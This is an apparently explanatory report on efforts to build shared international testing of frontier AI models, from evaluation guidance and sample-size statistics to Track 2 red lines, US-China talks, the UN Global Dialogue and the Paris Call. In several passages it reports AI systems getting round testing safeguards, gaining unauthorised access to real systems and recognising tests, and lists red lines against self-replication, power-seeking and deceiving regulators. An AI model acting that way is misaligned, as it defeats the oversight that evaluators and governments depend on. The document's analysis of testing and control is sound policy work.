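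The guidance has no section on language or translation, which is surprising because two of the three joint exercises tested models in nine or ten languages, and attention to languages and cultures was one of the eight points agreed in February.

### How many items a score needs

As a starting point, the guidance suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. This split has a drawback for the code test.

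Suppose the benchmark has 200 items and the laboratory holds back 25% of them, or 50, for the final score. The model passes 60% of those. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of items. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

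| Items behind the reported score | 95% margin at a 60% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50 (25% of 200) | ±14 points |
| 150 (75% of 200) | ±8 points |
| 200 (no items held for tuning) | ±7 points |
| 370 | ±5 points |

If the ministry had set a threshold of 70%, it could not have determined from the result on 50 items whether the model had crossed it. A score of 60% on all 200 items would have placed the model below the threshold with reasonable confidence, but the laboratory would have had no items left for tuning. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points while holding back only a quarter of the items would require a benchmark of nearly 1,500 items.

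Comparing two models is harder still. If a second model passed 70% of the 50 items, its 10-point lead would be well within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 19 points if the two scores are independent. Since both models attempted the same items, the laboratory could compare them more precisely by counting the items that only one of them passed.

Running each item several times reduces the margin of error, but only up to a point. Suppose the model solves half the items 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, which again averages 60%. Ten attempts at each of the 50 items would cut the margin from 14 points to about 9. More attempts would not bring it much below 8, because the laboratory would still have only 50 items to represent all the flaws that occur in real code. In another document, AI 800-3, NIST proposes statistical models that can often measure this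 kind of uncertainty more precisely, and demonstrates them on 22 frontier models.

According to a footnote in the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tuning items usually matters most, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark need not use 70–80% of it for tuning. The same reasoning applies to small benchmarks, where using most of the items for tuning makes the reported score less precise. If 50 items are enough to find a good prompt, the laboratory should tune on 50 and report on 150, for a margin of error of about 8 points. The guidance also recommends calculating in advance how many items a test needs, which would avoid most of this problem.

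### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance does not cover agents in any depth. It excludes red-teaming, propensity tests, human uplift studies, assessments that need expert judges, and "open-world" evaluations, a newer method. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a short introduction for Australian readers, has most of the same exclusions.

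Most of the evidence on severe risks comes from types of test that the guidance excludes. Checking a claim that a model cannot take over a company network requires an agent task like Zero Energy. OpenAI's and Amazon's thresholds for biological weapons require uplift studies, and assessing loss of control requires propensity tests. A laboratory could therefore follow all of the guidance and produce no direct evidence on any of these risks.

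Question-and-answer tests can still produce useful indirect evidence. A model that knows almost nothing about a dangerous subject is unlikely to give an expert much help with it. So these tests can identify models that don't need more expensive tests, provided that the evaluators elicit the models' abilities properly. They are much less informative about a model that scores well.

The members chose this starting point because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. They add that many of the practices also apply to agents, and they refer readers to work by METR, the research organisation RAND and others on the subjects they left out. The choice is sensible, but by July 2026 the Network could at least have included the lessons from its joint report on agents, which was already a year old.

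Excluding interpretation affects a shared framework more directly. If the ministry's laboratory reports 60% with a margin of 7 points, two countries can accept that figure, but the guidance gives them no way to decide whether 60% is too high.

### NIST AI 800-2

Much of the guidance draws on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary American draft on automated tests of language models. CAISI published the draft in early 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's members describe their own document as a complement to it, with more guidance for third-party evaluators on subjects such as elicitation, and they refer readers to the draft for details at almost every step.

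NIST itself wrote in February that the points agreed in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The United States therefore had a large influence on the common method, even though it took no part in the most recent joint test. The guidance also refers evaluators to British work on elicitation, a Singaporean starter kit, and testing software from both countries. The drawback for the other nine members is that the guidance they finished in July still cites the first public draft of AI 800-2, which CAISI can revise without asking them.

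### Open questions and the next step

In February the members also listed five questions they had not agreed on. By July individual institutes had published papers on three of them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these papers.

Singapore's institute addressed how to test a whole AI system, such as a bank's customer-service assistant, rather than just the model inside it. A system also includes instructions, data, tools and filters, any of which can make it safer or more dangerous than the model alone. The paper recommends using realistic test environments and measuring how a system reached a result as well as the result itself. It also favours combining fixed rules, automated graders and people, an approach the joint tests support.

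Canada's institute wants evaluators to share as much as possible about the purpose and method of a test, but to withhold dangerous material on weapons and hacking, along with details of successful jailbreaks. This complicates mutual recognition, because the withheld material belongs to the tests that foreign governments would most want to check. They would need some confidential way to see it.

France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time, money and computing power to start with the decision the test will inform and ask which results would change it. A quick test can then show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. In the code example, a model that passed 20% of 50 items would be far below a 70% threshold even with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the ministry could stop there. If the model passed 60%, testing more items could change the decision, so the ministry should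 pay for them.

Two questions from February have no such paper: how flexible a template for test reports should be, and whether evaluations should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. The second question matters more for frontier risk, because without such an account nobody can justify setting a threshold at 70% instead of 50% or 90%.

The members' next task is to write further guidance, with particular attention to agents. The July announcement gives no date for it and does not name the institute that will write it. In February, by contrast, UK AISI had promised that the UK, as coordinator for 2026, would lead the work on more detailed guidance and produce it "later this year", and the first document was ready within five months. Agents are a harder subject, so the members may have been reluctant to promise a date they could miss. In November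 2026, the governments behind the Paris Call gave the Network a further role, before it had any common guidance on testing agents.

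## Proposals from scientists' dialogues and from China

China is not a member of the Network, so Chinese and Western specialists have held many of their discussions about frontier tests at unofficial meetings. In these meetings, which diplomats call "Track 2" dialogues, well-connected experts speak for themselves and not for their governments. Much of the appeal is that they can't commit anyone to anything. A government that proposes a joint test has to decide how much access to offer foreigners and then defend the offer at home, but it can ignore a professor's suggestion of the same test if the idea is badly received.

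In July 1986, when the Reagan administration would not negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests, American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site under an agreement between an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its soil, which many officials had doubted. Monitoring AI is harder because an evaluator needs to use the model itself, whereas a seismometer works from a distance.

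### Red lines and safety cases

The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, according to the organisers, IDAIS. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed the first three statements. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements.

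In March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines in Beijing. No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The other four prohibit seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules.

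The cyberattack line leaves much for evaluators to decide. The Astra models took over the UK institute's hardened network, which looks like the ability the scientists wanted to rule out, but the models' cyber safeguards were off. The Beijing text does not specify whether "able" describes a model with or without its safeguards, so a developer and a regulator could look at the same result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the line.

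Two months after the scientists met in Beijing, ministers in Seoul named some of the same dangers. The scientists may have influenced the ministers, but both groups also drew on the same research.

At their September 2024 meeting in Venice, the scientists proposed a procedure for keeping AI systems within the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for a "Safety Assurance Framework", under which developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross the lines, as reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists wanted early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. Models under these thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince other scientists that the system is safe. A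 state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release.

Governments could, for example, set the red line at completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack and the warning level at 16. A developer whose model usually completed 10 steps would continue routine testing. If its next model completed 20, the developer would have to write a safety case while the model was still short of the red line. This works only if abilities grow gradually enough for some model to score between the two levels. Success on the UK institute's hardest range jumped from none to all between two models, so a warning level based on it would have given no warning. A test that gives credit for partial progress would work better.

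The scientists asked for safety cases as well as tests because, they wrote, testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". That judgment was reasonable in 2024, and later evidence that some models recognise tests has strengthened it. But nobody has yet shown how to write a quantitative safety case for a frontier model that would convince a sceptical scientist. If governments had enforced the requirement strictly, it might have effectively banned the most capable models, which some signatories might have accepted.

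The scientists in Venice also made the most ambitious proposal on institutions. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and, over time, set standards and use verification methods to enforce each country's version of the framework. Countries that complied would keep access to one another's markets. The scientists also wanted funding for research on ways for one state to verify what a developer or another state claims about a model.

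At the 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the scientists returned to the red lines and asked that they be specific enough to verify. They also wanted the lines to account for what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. This fixes one problem with the Beijing list, since a very capable model may never attempt an attack. It also makes the lines harder to test, because a few runs without bad behavior are weak evidence of a model's tendencies.

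The three statements contain no deadlines. The demand for registration in the Beijing statement is the most urgent, since the scientists wanted governments to begin immediately, but they did not say which office should keep the register. The international body proposed in Venice has no name, founding members or budget.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, was published in May 2025. It grew out of a conference in Singapore that April, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The participants sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

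The part on assessment is a research agenda for evaluators, covering audit methods and benchmarks, the science of measurement, tests of dangerous capabilities and propensities, and ways to estimate the risk of losing control. It also calls for secure evaluation infrastructure, so that outside testers can examine a model closely without leaking it. Work on this infrastructure would help every framework that depends on outside testers, because developers often cite security as a reason to limit access.

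The participants also argued that competing companies and countries have an interest in sharing some kinds of safety research, since an accident caused by one of them could hurt them all. This argument is more modest than the one from Venice and probably easier for officials to accept, because they would be funding and sharing research rather than submitting their national rules to an international body. Researchers can follow the Consensus by choosing different projects, but it sets no tasks or dates for governments or developers, so a company could ignore it for years without breaking a promise.

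### What China has offered

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China's government released in Shanghai in July 2025, also calls for a system to test and evaluate AI risks and for countries to share information about threats. It does not specify who would run the tests.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, made a more concrete offer in Geneva in July 2026, in the same week as the first UN Global Dialogue. It launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at a summit of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources, according to Tanner and colleagues. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt, so the term includes frontier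 models and many weaker ones.

On 8 July the same summit held a workshop on evaluating foundation models. Its topics included global benchmarking, routes to standardisation, and international initiatives to develop evaluation systems together (Future Ethics, 2026). The workshop built on the ITU's work on benchmarks. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes a standard in which testers analyse what the assessment requires, prepare the environment and datasets, test the model, analyse the results and possibly publish them.

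Because of the word "possibly", two laboratories could follow the workflow and publish nothing. The workflow also includes no threshold at which anybody must act. CAICT's initiative is looser still, since it is an invitation to contribute. It could still be useful, particularly to countries that cannot afford to build tests, and Chinese institutes have experience with Chinese-language evaluation that could have helped the Network's joint exercises. Whether the initiative helps with severe risks depends on what participants contribute, and organisations will share a reading test more readily than a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

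The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to set up that month, has more legal weight but less to do with testing. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its aims include keeping AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by RCC, which coordinates communications among former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these requires a member to test a model, give foreign evaluators access to one, or accept another member's results.

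WAICO would most likely become involved in testing by harmonising standards, for example if its Council adopted CAICT's benchmarks. But China has promoted the organisation partly by stressing how little it requires of members. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that joining would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. Some members would surely consider a duty to test models before release an unnecessary constraint.

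The countries that signed at the end of July included Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of them builds frontier models, so a requirement for members to test their own models would have applied almost entirely to China.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments began to discuss the subject directly in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they talked about guardrails for the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting these models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent thought China was willing to talk because the United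 States was ahead.

In September the United States and China agreed to continue their talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called that month's meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but their officials had already met on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. President Trump publicly rejected guardrails while the new talks went on.

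Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said the next day that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, and the two countries had agreed to set up the incident channel.

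The plan first explicitly included testing on 10 November, when Bessent said in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. An exchange of best practices is much less than a joint test, and could consist of two officials describing how their own institutes work. The incident channel was further along, but as of 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

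### What a shared test gives away

Supporters of shared tests argue that rivals are more dangerous when they have to guess what each other's models can do. If Chinese officials wrongly believe that an American model can disable a power grid, they may rush out a weaker model of their own or prepare for an attack that isn't coming. A test that both sides accept could correct the mistake. Both governments also have reason to fear third parties, such as a criminal group that uses a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, and each would want to know beforehand which models could help carry out such an attack.

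The main objection to sharing test results is that they also give the other side useful intelligence. Former American officials have used this point to argue for talks, telling Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but Chinese officials can read this argument too. If each side joins mainly to learn about the other, each will also try to reveal as little as it can.

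How much a test gives away depends on which parts of it the two sides share.

| What they share | How it helps | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Marking rules and report formats | Scores become comparable | Very little |
| Test tasks | Either side can run them on its own models | Which abilities worry the other side, and material for training |
| Scores | Each gets notice of a dangerous ability | How far ahead or behind the other is |
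| Attack logs and successful jailbreaks | Developers can fix the same weakness | Working methods of attack |
| Access to an unreleased model | Outsiders can check a score | Its abilities in detail, and perhaps how to copy them |

Sharing test tasks can help others train models to perform them. A cyber range with automatic scoring is also a good place to train a model to hack, since the model can try thousands of times and learn from each score. If the UK institute gave a rival its hardest range, it could speed up development of the hacking ability it wanted to monitor.

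A reciprocal deal on access to models would also be difficult because it would give China much more than the United States, unless it included unreleased Chinese models. The leading American models are closed, while Chinese developers have released many of their strongest models openly, so American evaluators can already download them and test them however they like. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without needing an agreement with China. American accusations that Chinese companies have stolen AI technology make such a deal even harder.

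The two governments could avoid most of these problems by sharing only scoring rules and report formats, and "best practices" will probably mean something close to that. This would help each government understand the other's published scores, but neither could tell whether developers had reported them honestly. A developer could report a low score to reassure a rival or a high one to impress an investor.

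The verification research that the scientists asked for in Venice is meant to narrow this gap. For example, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the model file before a test, and an inspector could later confirm that the company still had the same file without taking a copy. The fingerprint would not prove that customers or soldiers were using that file, so the inspector would also need some way to check the computers that run the model. That is a much larger request, and neither government has publicly offered to allow such checks.

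## The UN Global Dialogue and the leaders' call of September 2026

Governments outside the US-China talks can raise testing at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, fulfilling a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. In September, the leaders of about twenty countries asked for much more, including mandatory tests and perhaps a new international institution.

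### Why the Dialogue takes no decisions

Under the resolution, governments and others meet to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. They can do this without agreeing on anything. Two of the resolution's topics, the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI and interoperability, bear directly on tests. Interoperability means that countries with different rules can still use each other's evidence.

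Proposals from the floor go into the co-chairs' summary, which is not binding. Governments therefore have little reason to block proposals they dislike, which helps in such a large forum, but they can also ignore those proposals afterwards.

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) pointed out before the first session that the UN's new mechanisms are meant to coordinate rather than enforce, and that they exclude military uses of AI. That exclusion complicates frontier testing, because a model that can take over a hardened company network would be as valuable to an army as to a criminal. A state could therefore refuse to discuss its models' results by calling them a military matter.

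The Dialogue gets its evidence from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which must present its findings at every session. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and were selected through an independent review of more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel.

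The Panel released a preliminary report about a week before the first session. The Panel estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the Panel also identifies a lack of robust mechanisms for evaluating autonomous agents. It finds more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and describes governance as largely voluntary.

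Tanner and colleagues report that Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend remedies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence. Their caution is defensible, but it means that neither UN body can turn the Panel's findings into rules. The Panel can report that tests for agents are missing but won't propose any, and the Dialogue has no power to adopt the proposals it hears.

### Testing at the Geneva session

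Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The second morning included a three-hour discussion of safety and interoperability, which is automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Rebecca Finlay of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, who co-chaired the discussion, recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed the day before that frontier systems need common baselines and common methods to verify them.

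Finlay wanted companies to disclose more, along with benchmarks, standards and third-party evaluations to help outsiders understand the disclosures. She also suggested measuring the field's progress against a shared baseline at each session of the Dialogue.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, proposed linking countries' "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers test AI applications under a regulator's supervision before releasing them widely. Regulators could then run joint pilots and share the evidence. Gill offered this as a guidepost, not a recommendation.

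Two other speakers disagreed about how hard it is to connect one country's rules with another's. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said Japan and Southeast Asian countries are comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with the regional one and have found far more common ground than gaps. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, described more difficulty. His company had tried to build an AI model that would match the requirements of different laws and standards, and found that the same word could mean different things in each. In his example, "transparency" under an ISO standard means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means the company can produce evidence such as system logs.

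Both speakers may be right. Iida was comparing broad frameworks, one of them a voluntary code, whereas Infosys must follow binding laws, and compliance depends on the details. Frontier tests are closer to Ahmed's case, since small differences in method led the Network's laboratories to get different scores on the same benchmark.

### Capacity first or safety first

In the written submissions, governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. This split is limited evidence of disagreement, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart first and second place were and the respondents were self-selected. The two priorities also overlap, since a government without trained evaluators has to rely on others to judge whether a model is safe. Kenya, for example, wrote tests for the Network but relied on Singapore to run and score them. Funding computers and staff in Nairobi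 would build capacity and also improve safety testing.

The priorities conflict when money is short, because a country that pays for data centres and schools may have nothing left for evaluators. The US, which has the most frontier developers, sent a White House adviser who talked about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The US delegation emphasised neither priority.

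### Costa Rica's minimum list

Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the discussion with Finlay, made the session's most concrete proposal on testing. She argued that the world has enough AI principles but no common way to prove that anyone is following them. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. In her view, countries with so much computing power also influence which risks evaluators measure, which benchmarks they accept and which languages they test.

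Diplomats had complained of the same gap in February. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) describes the lack of shared safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap. In response, Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", a short list of elements on which countries should make progress before the second session in May 2027.

| Element | When | Existing work it could build on |
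|---|---|---|
| Shared terminology | Before the 2027 session | OECD and ISO definitions |
| Comparable risk classifications | Before the 2027 session | Developers' safety frameworks, which disagree with one another |
| Consistent documentation | Before the 2027 session | The common questions in the G7 reporting framework |
| Interoperable incident reporting | Before the 2027 session | The OECD's classification of AI incidents |
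| Multilingual evaluation methods | Before the 2027 session | The Network's joint tests in nine and ten languages |
| Mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification | No date, only "pathways" towards it | The Network's guidance on automated tests |

The third column shows that work has already begun on nearly everything in the list, but Costa Rica did not name a body to finish any of it. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University had proposed something similar in January, and its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) did include a UN platform to facilitate the work.

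The date is also a weak deadline, because Costa Rica asked countries to "advance" the five elements, and almost any activity would count. If two agencies had circulated a draft glossary by May 2027 but no regulator used it, Costa Rica could fairly say that terminology had advanced. The Seoul companies' promise to publish a document was much easier to check.

Chatham House thinks the five elements are achievable by 2027 because they are technical and "not overtly political", and suggests that coalitions of willing countries could start on them. This seems right for documentation and for multilingual methods, where the joint tests have already exposed specific faults such as unreliable automated graders, but less convincing for risk classifications. If one country puts a model that finds software flaws in its highest risk class and another treats it as an ordinary security tool, they probably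 disagree about how much risk to accept. A published conversion table could make their classes comparable, but it would not resolve that disagreement.

Chatham House also accepts that the UN process can't bind the United States or China and expects it to work best among other countries. Those countries could agree on a format for test reports and then ask for it whenever an American or Chinese developer wants to sell to them.

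### The co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs of the Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw convergence emerging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist and need sustained investment.
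- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and more coherence among existing initiatives.

The four areas therefore include interoperability as a general aim, but none mentions frontier models or a common test. Capacity, the governments' first choice, appears in the first two areas. López and Tammsaar also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The disagreement over institutional forms affects Costa Rica's list most, because countries that disagree about institutions will struggle to choose one to take responsibility for it.

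The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. A smaller group of governments, which did not face this difficulty, asked for more two weeks later.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland started *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which appeared on 21 September. The leaders who signed it wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They gave no examples, but the incidents at Hugging Face and at Britain's AI Security Institute that summer fit the description.

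The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This is stronger than the Seoul commitments, under which companies considered outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But a company can drop a test that it has imposed on itself. The signatories could legislate, for instance by making a test a condition of sale in their own markets, but the call does not commit any of them to do so.

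Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. This combines the two priorities that had divided the written submissions in Geneva.

The leaders' most ambitious request is that the UN's member states "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had proposed a similar body. The leaders' proposal is somewhat weaker because it leaves out the scientists' incentive of market access for countries that comply.

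Convening states when a model crosses a threshold would require someone to set the threshold, someone to declare that a model had crossed it, and a rule on how quickly to make that declaration. Speed matters because testers may report late. Britain's institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the launch, so an international body that waited for them would have convened states to discuss a model that customers were already using. To avoid this, the developer or the tester would have to notify the body before release, which the call does not ask either of them to do.

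### Who signed and who did not

The list of 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. Either another country had joined overnight or the count included Finland twice, since both its president and prime minister signed. The call remains open to other leaders, and the Paris Call of November 2026 cites it.

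Stanciuc names the main absentees as the United States and China, which build most frontier models, along with the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign. Of the Network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission's president) signed. Britain did not sign but may not oppose the idea, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

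The call has some support across political lines. Kenya and South Africa signed it and also belong to China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed it, as did most of the Nordic countries.

The Dutch government published the call on 22 September, a day before a meeting of the UN Security Council. Unlike the Dialogue's summaries, the Council's decisions can bind every member state. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them, and none of the five was on the list of 21 September. An institution with powers of verification would need at least the United States and China, which build most frontier models.

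### What is fixed for New York

The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, both ambassadors to the UN, as co-chairs. The Panel will present its next annual report.

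Unlike their predecessors, Williams and Cha must also hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center says will take place in September 2027. Tanner and colleagues had earlier expected the review to coincide with the May session.

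This is the closest the UN process comes to a decision on AI. Unlike Costa Rica's list, it has named people in charge, and its result will go to a review. But governments only have to agree on which areas matter most, and testing may not be one of them. As of mid-November, the co-chairs had not yet settled the themes or the form of the consultations.

The Dialogue has no mandate beyond May, though more than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. Finlay's suggestion would imply using the New York session to check progress on Costa Rica's five elements. If Williams and Cha want to do that, they will first have to find someone to report on the elements.

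## The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, met about fifty heads of government, company executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The declaration that followed, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, contains the most direct promise so far of a shared way to test frontier models. At Seoul each company had promised to write its own framework, and in September 2026 some twenty leaders had asked UN members to explore a new institution. In Paris, governments and developers jointly promised to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", but they did not say who would write it or by when.

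### Who signed

The first list of signatories is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). That list differs from the one the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a day later.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK |
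| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

According to the Dutch page, everyone on its list signed on 9 November. But the Canadian page, last updated that evening, lacks three of the nine governments and notes that the text remains open to new endorsements. The three probably joined late. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a news agency report in ABC Color, counted eight countries at the meeting, so at least one of the nine seems to have signed without attending. It is unclear whether Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, withdrew or was left off the Dutch list by mistake.

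*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon and xAI are on neither list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so the American absence was not for lack of an invitation. France, Japan and the UK signed, but they had stayed out of the leaders' call in September. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence from that earlier call in its headline.

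Several of the companies do not build general-purpose frontier models. Synthesia makes AI video, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models. The clauses for frontier developers therefore matter mainly for OpenAI and Anthropic, and less so for Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. As of December 2025, Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

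### The promises in outline

None of the commitments has a deadline. The signatories come closest to setting one in the preamble, where they describe the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits the word "verification", but the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it, so Canada may have posted an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect because none of the commitments sets up a way to verify anything.

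| Promise | Who must act | What must exist at the end | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Policy makers, researchers and developers | A framework for evaluation and risk management | Nobody named |
| Publication of findings | All signatories | Non-sensitive results in a standard format | Nobody named |
| Shared repository | All signatories | A repository open to the public | Anyone can look |
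| Compliance with safety standards | All signatories | Nothing new | National authorities, with independent evaluators |
| Disclosure of abilities, limits and known risks | Developers | Disclosures, to an unstated audience | Nobody named |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | Support for evaluators "where appropriate" | Nobody named |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | A means of stopping models, including in training and internal use | Nobody named |
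| Internal governance | Developers | A structure with defined responsibilities | An independent overseer, not identified |
| Incident sharing and early warning | Policy makers, researchers and developers | Possibly a cooperation mechanism | Nobody named |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments | Secure and confidential channels | Nobody named |

The repository, the shutdown mechanisms and the whistleblower channels are the easiest to check, because each either exists or doesn't. An outsider could look for the repository and the channels today, but confirming that a shutdown mechanism works would require access to a developer's systems.

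### A common framework and a public repository

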